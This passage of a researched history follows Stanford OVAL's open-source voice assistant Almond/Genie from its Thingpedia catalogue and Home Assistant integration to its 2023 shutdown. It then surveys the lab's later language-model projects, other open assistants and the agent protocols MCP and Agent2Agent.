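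Five months later, Ponnusamy and colleagues agreed with Lam about labelling but showed that Amazon's data was valuable even without labels. When Alexa misunderstands a request, people often reword it. If Alexa hears "play maj and dragons", for example, the customer may say more clearly "play imagine dragons", meaning the band. Ponnusamy and colleagues used three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers to calculate which rewordings most often succeeded. They counted a request as a failure if the customer interrupted Alexa or gave up after it could not help. Alexa then made the successful substitutions automatically, which reduced errors by more than 30% on the requests it reworded.

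OVAL could not do this because it did not have millions of customers repeating themselves. Lam was right that labelling by hand was not viable, but eliminating the cost of labelling did not remove Amazon's advantage or its reason to keep customers' requests.

### What large language models changed

Ordinary text was a better source of knowledge about language, because a network already trained on it needed fewer examples of how people phrase things. *Schema2QA* used BERT, a network that Google had trained on general English by having it fill in missing words, and scored 70%. An older network without BERT scored 58% with the same training questions. In the MultiWOZ experiment, synthetic dialogues gave two-thirds of full accuracy with BERT and about half without it.

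*AutoQA* (Xu, Semnani and colleagues, 2020) replaced crowd workers with software that paraphrased sentences. Accuracy was 62.9%, about 6 points lower than with human paraphrases and expert-written phrases.

When Robino asked about GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger language model, in 2020, Campagna called its results from a few examples "honestly impressive", but thought it would be hard to use for a particular task because it was too large to retrain easily. Later assistants mostly avoided the problem by not retraining the model. A developer describes the available functions in the prompt, the text given to the model along with the user's request, and the model writes the function call. Adding a skill can be as simple as adding its description. Thingpedia's entries, which listed functions, inputs and results, already contained most of the information required for such a prompt.

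This removed most of the labelling cost that OVAL had set out to reduce, and most of the need for OVAL's templates. It also settled much of the 2019 argument. Gruber's caution held up for about three years, until the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success depended on training at a scale that no university lab could afford, but not on recordings like Amazon's.

A new assistant therefore no longer needs a large team of labellers, but it does need a language model. Training one of the strongest takes far more computing than the ten hours on one machine that LUInet took. A small project can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Smaller open-weight models work on a home computer with a good graphics processor, so a request need not leave the house. The most capable models are closed, and people can use them only by sending their requests to a company's servers.

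Open assistants also depend on companies continuing to publish their models. In 2020, OVAL's best results already relied on a network that Google had trained and released for free.

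## What the lab released, who used it and what followed

Lam wanted the public to use the assistant. At Snowbird in July 2018, the goal was to put users "back in the driver seat" within five years. The goal in the grant proposal a few months later was to have the world's best virtual assistant and a thriving open ecosystem by 2023. In 2020, Campagna described a more modest plan to Robino. The lab would release a product in 2021 for a small group of enthusiasts who cared about privacy, use it to raise more money, and then attract enough volunteers and companies for the project to support itself.

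OVAL got roughly as far as the enthusiasts. By February 2023 the assistant had stopped working in Home Assistant, its most important partner.

### From a class project to Home Assistant

Almond began in spring 2015 as a Stanford class project called Sabrina, which explored a distributed alternative to IFTTT. The first paper to use the name Almond appeared in April 2017. By then the group had an Android app and was working on a server version, which Stanford later hosted as Almond Web. The server code dates back to February 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Genie As A Service and Thingpedia*, an entry in a public index of open-source software.

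In 2019 the project won a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. The foundation's summary covers most of Lam's plan, from Thingpedia to federated assistants, and adds a large research programme for college and high-school students. The same year, Popular Science gave Lam's work on private assistants a Best of What's New award for security, according to the Brown Institute's *Monica Lam*.

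Home Assistant's developers contacted OVAL that autumn and added Almond to their software in November. Many of their users already ran a server at home because they did not want a company controlling their devices, so they were a natural audience for Almond. The developers admitted that Almond was not yet as good as Alexa or Google Assistant but said this didn't matter, because an assistant that knows everything about a home has to be open and protect privacy. They asked users to send in the sentences they wanted to say to their devices and to correct LUInet's translations in an online training console, which gave OVAL a way to collect real commands from volunteers.

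Almond still needed a wake word, the phrase that makes a smart speaker start listening. Campagna told Robino that no easy-to-use open-source software existed for detecting one. OVAL eventually used a commercial product from Picovoice, and Lam told Picovoice that the alternatives the lab had tried did not perform as well.

### The plan for a product

The Sloan Foundation (2020), an American research funder, gave OVAL $1 million to build and pilot a first prototype for consumers. Campagna still called Almond a research prototype, and said the new money would pay for a "truly usable" assistant. It would focus on the most common requests, such as music, news, weather and timers. The target, according to slides for Lam's Stanford research course, *Democratizing Virtual Assistants* (2020), was an assistant with the ten most popular skills by June 2021.

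Lam told Stanford HAI that the lab saw itself as "the new Firefox", after the browser made by the non-profit Mozilla. But Firefox could open existing websites when it came out, whereas Almond could not use Alexa skills. Campagna expected people to choose Almond more for its privacy than for the experience of using it. That might have been enough for enthusiasts, but it fell short of Lam's own standard that a private assistant would have to be at least as convenient as Alexa.

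In 2021 the Sloan Foundation added $250,000 to make the assistant faster, more accurate and better at handling errors, and to run a pilot with 1,000 users. It described the pilot as the technology's "first real world application for consumers" (Sloan Foundation, 2021). The foundation's record includes no results, and it is unclear whether the pilot took place.

The student research programme happened at least on a small scale. In Lam's 2020 course, beginners worked in groups of two or three on five-week projects. Suggested topics included home automation, personal finance and conversations about music. It is unclear whether OVAL ever ran a larger, national programme with high-school students.

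The plans for health data also had few visible results. Campagna told Robino that a paper from the Taiwanese electronics company HTC and National Taiwan University used ThingTalk technology to audit the sharing of medical data. Campagna did not mention any patients using the system.

Much of the National Science Foundation's money supported research that never became part of the assistant. The foundation's list of papers from the grant includes work on body tracking for virtual reality, on translating training conversations into other languages, and on Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot for small talk that Campagna hoped to add to Almond. Chirpy Cardinal entered an Amazon contest for chatbots on Alexa, where it had thousands of conversations a day, more than the number of users planned for the Sloan pilot. It came second out of nine, with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5.

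### How Thingpedia compared with the commercial catalogues

In 2018 Thingpedia covered just over 60 devices with about 200 functions, while Alexa had 40,000 skills. Stanford University reported that, by Google's count, Google Assistant had more than a million "capabilities" by 2020.

These numbers count different things. An Alexa skill usually worked alone, but ThingTalk could combine functions, so 100 functions that supply information and 100 that act on it would give 10,000 possible pairs. A large catalogue was also less useful than it seemed, since Google later deleted its voice apps and few people appeared to miss them. But Thingpedia was still tiny, and combining functions could not help someone whose bank was missing from the catalogue.

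In November 2021 Stanford HAI reported that Genie supported "over 700 IoT devices", meaning household devices with an internet connection. The figure probably counts products that Genie could reach through Home Assistant, not entries written for Thingpedia, so the apparent tenfold increase since 2018 probably doesn't mean that Thingpedia grew that much. Lam told Picovoice that Genie controlled devices through the collaboration with Home Assistant. The 2020 course slides include a proposal to cover 1,000 devices with "tens of abstract devices", so that one description of a light would work for every brand that Home Assistant could control.

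If so, the growth came mostly from Home Assistant's volunteers, who had already written the code for connecting to each product. Relying on their code was a sensible shortcut for lights and locks, but it did nothing for banks, shops or airlines, where Lam most feared a monopoly.

OVAL also tried to do without a catalogue. With the DIYA prototype, a person could demonstrate a task in the Chrome browser, add a few spoken commands and save the result as a skill. DIYA could express 81% of the routines that people proposed, and 80% of those surveyed found it useful. Another system, RUSS, followed written customer-service instructions on websites and chose the right actions 76.7% of the time. Both worked on ordinary web pages, so businesses did not have to write anything for them. OpenAI's Operator took the same general approach in 2025, with a far more capable model.

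### Genie at the end of 2021

OVAL changed the assistant's name from Almond to Genie, already the name of the toolkit, in November 2021. The lab wanted a name that would work in any language and had considered Coco, Mario and Nico, according to *Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond Renamed Genie*, an article on the news site Voicebot. The change came amid discussions about turning the assistant into a commercial product.

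On November 10 OVAL held its workshop on the World Wide Voice Web and demonstrated Genie live. By then it could play music, podcasts and news, recommend restaurants, and set reminders and timers, which was close to what Campagna had promised. Lam hoped the voice web would grow as the original web had, slowly at first and then unstoppably.

A month later the team showed Genie at a Home Assistant event, running on a Baidu smart speaker with modified software and on a Pi Zero, a very small, cheap computer. Both relied on a Genie server in Home Assistant and on cloud services for speech and language. Home Assistant wrote that Stanford was still preparing Genie for general use, six months after the planned release.

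People who tried it afterwards had mixed results. On Home Assistant's forum, one user was "extremely impressed overall" but found Genie "rubbish at math". Another was still using Almond, which answered "what is 20 + 2" with "Your current location is unknown". Home Assistant's store offered that user only the old Almond, and Genie had to be installed as a test version by following separate instructions. A third user got an expired-certificate message after every command and suspected a fault on Stanford's servers.

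Some of the forum posters, the enthusiasts Campagna wanted to start with, could not install Genie or get an answer from it. A few posts are not enough to tell how well it worked for most people.

### The shutdown

Home Assistant removed its Almond integration on February 1, 2023. The integration no longer worked and "the services have been shut down", according to Frenck's *2023.2* (2023), that month's release notes. Frenck, a Home Assistant developer, did not say when or why the services had closed. He wrote that nobody was using another integration removed that day but did not say this about Almond, so Almond's removal is poor evidence that people had lost interest in it.

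The last change to the code for Genie's cloud service and Thingpedia came on March 5, 2023. Two years later, Ecosyste.ms listed no newer changes, and 85 reported problems and requests were still open. Lam's five years ended in July 2023. The world's best assistant and the thriving ecosystem were also due that year, but by then the public could not use Almond in Home Assistant.

The shutdown exposed a weakness in the plan for open competition. Anyone could copy Almond's code, but most users relied on a server that somebody else paid for. When that server closed, Almond stopped working for them, much as Google's voice apps did a few months later. Lam had designed the service so that other organisations could host it, but Home Assistant chose to build its own assistant.

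OVAL's reliance on doctoral students probably contributed to the project's end. Campagna, who had written the original assistant and a large part of the later code, completed a doctoral thesis in 2021. The other developers Campagna named to Robino were also doctoral students. Someone has to keep renewing an assistant's certificates and fixing its connections whenever a service changes, but students need publishable results and leave when they graduate. ChatGPT's release must also have made it harder to justify further work on LUInet.

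### OVAL's work with language models

OVAL continued its work, shifting from carrying out people's requests to answering their questions accurately. Its chatbot WikiChat looks up passages in Wikipedia and checks a language model's statements against them before replying. Stanford HAI reports that WikiChat was 97.3% factually accurate in simulated conversations. It outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by 3.9% on well-known subjects, 38.6% on obscure ones and 51% on recent ones. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gave WikiChat its research award in 2024. The Brown Institute says the award was for "eliminating hallucination", meaning a model's invented facts, but an accuracy of 97.3% means that some errors remained.

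WikiChat also continued the lab's work on privacy in a small way. The researchers used the GPT-4 version to train a much smaller model, based on Meta's LLaMA, with little loss of quality. An organisation can run a model that size on its own hardware, so its users' questions don't have to go to OpenAI.

STORM, another OVAL project, researches a topic online and writes a long report with citations. By early 2025, about 22,000 people had bookmarked its code on the software site GitHub, compared with 299 for Genie's cloud service, according to Stanford OVAL's page there. Bookmarks don't measure use, but they show that software developers were far more interested in STORM. The lab has also reused the Genie name for Genie Worksheets, a tool for building reliable agents with language models.

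Lam's emphasis has also changed. Her profile on Stanford's computer science department website describes current work on research assistants that can make discoveries in biomedicine and other technical fields, and stresses that the lab's tools are open source. The engineering school's undated page about her still describes the research as conversational assistants "with an emphasis on privacy protection". On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Stanford OVAL still says it envisions an open World Wide Voice Web. Openness has remained central to the lab's work, but its best-known projects since 2023 do not manage people's accounts, so they do not go beyond Genie in addressing who controls the data in those accounts.

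### Other open assistants

Home Assistant introduced its own, much simpler assistant, Assist, in the release that removed Almond. Assist compared each command with sentences that 112 volunteers had written, and it worked in 22 languages from the start. Writing a sentence in one's own language takes far less skill than writing a Thingpedia entry, which may be why Home Assistant found contributors so quickly. The same release let people chat with GPT-3, but not yet use it to control anything in the home.

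Three months later, Frenck's *2023.5* (2023) announced that people could speak to Assist and, if they chose, keep everything on their own hardware. Home Assistant's *2024.6* (2024) added language models that could control devices. According to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*, these models allow Assist to understand a wider range of commands, and people can choose which model to use. Home Assistant was still improving its voice features in December 2026, when Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026) listed "next-generation voice" in the latest version.

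Assist has achieved much of what OVAL wanted for the home, but there is little sign that it came from OVAL's work. Frenck credited Home Assistant's own community and its collection of sentences. The one direct link is a 2019 upgrade to Home Assistant's conversation software, made so that Almond could use it. That may have made it easier to add other assistants later.

Mycroft, another open-source assistant, also survived its company only because volunteers kept working on it. The company gave control of its user forum to Neon, a partner project, as a participant explained in *How Long Will this Forum Remain Active*. OpenVoiceOS, a community project and a leading open voice assistant, continued to develop the technology. Like OVAL, it presents itself as an alternative to assistants that send people's commands to Amazon, Google or Apple. According to NLnet's *OpenVoiceOS*, the project received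 a grant from October 2025 to produce its first stable release and make it easier for new users to get started. Ten years after Sabrina, OpenVoiceOS was therefore still at the stage where Genie had stopped.

The newer OpenClaw is closer to Lam's idea of a general assistant. It is an open-source program that people run on their own devices and talk to through the messaging apps they already use. Its description mentions no connection to OVAL. As with Almond, running OpenClaw at home keeps requests private only if the language model runs there too.

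### Open protocols for agents

Large AI companies have since built something like Thingpedia. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A service describes its functions and their inputs once, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use them. Lam had offered businesses nearly the same arrangement. Unlike OVAL, Anthropic had the advantage of an assistant that many people already used.

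Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies exchange tasks. An organisation can publish a description of its agent on its own website for other agents to find, much as OVAL had proposed for voice agents in 2021. Neither company necessarily borrowed from OVAL, since both problems have fairly obvious solutions once assistants can read ordinary descriptions.

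These protocols reduce the duplicated work that Lam had complained about, but the company behind an assistant can still decide which services its users may connect and which one to recommend. Neither protocol came with an equivalent of ThingTalk's sharing rules.
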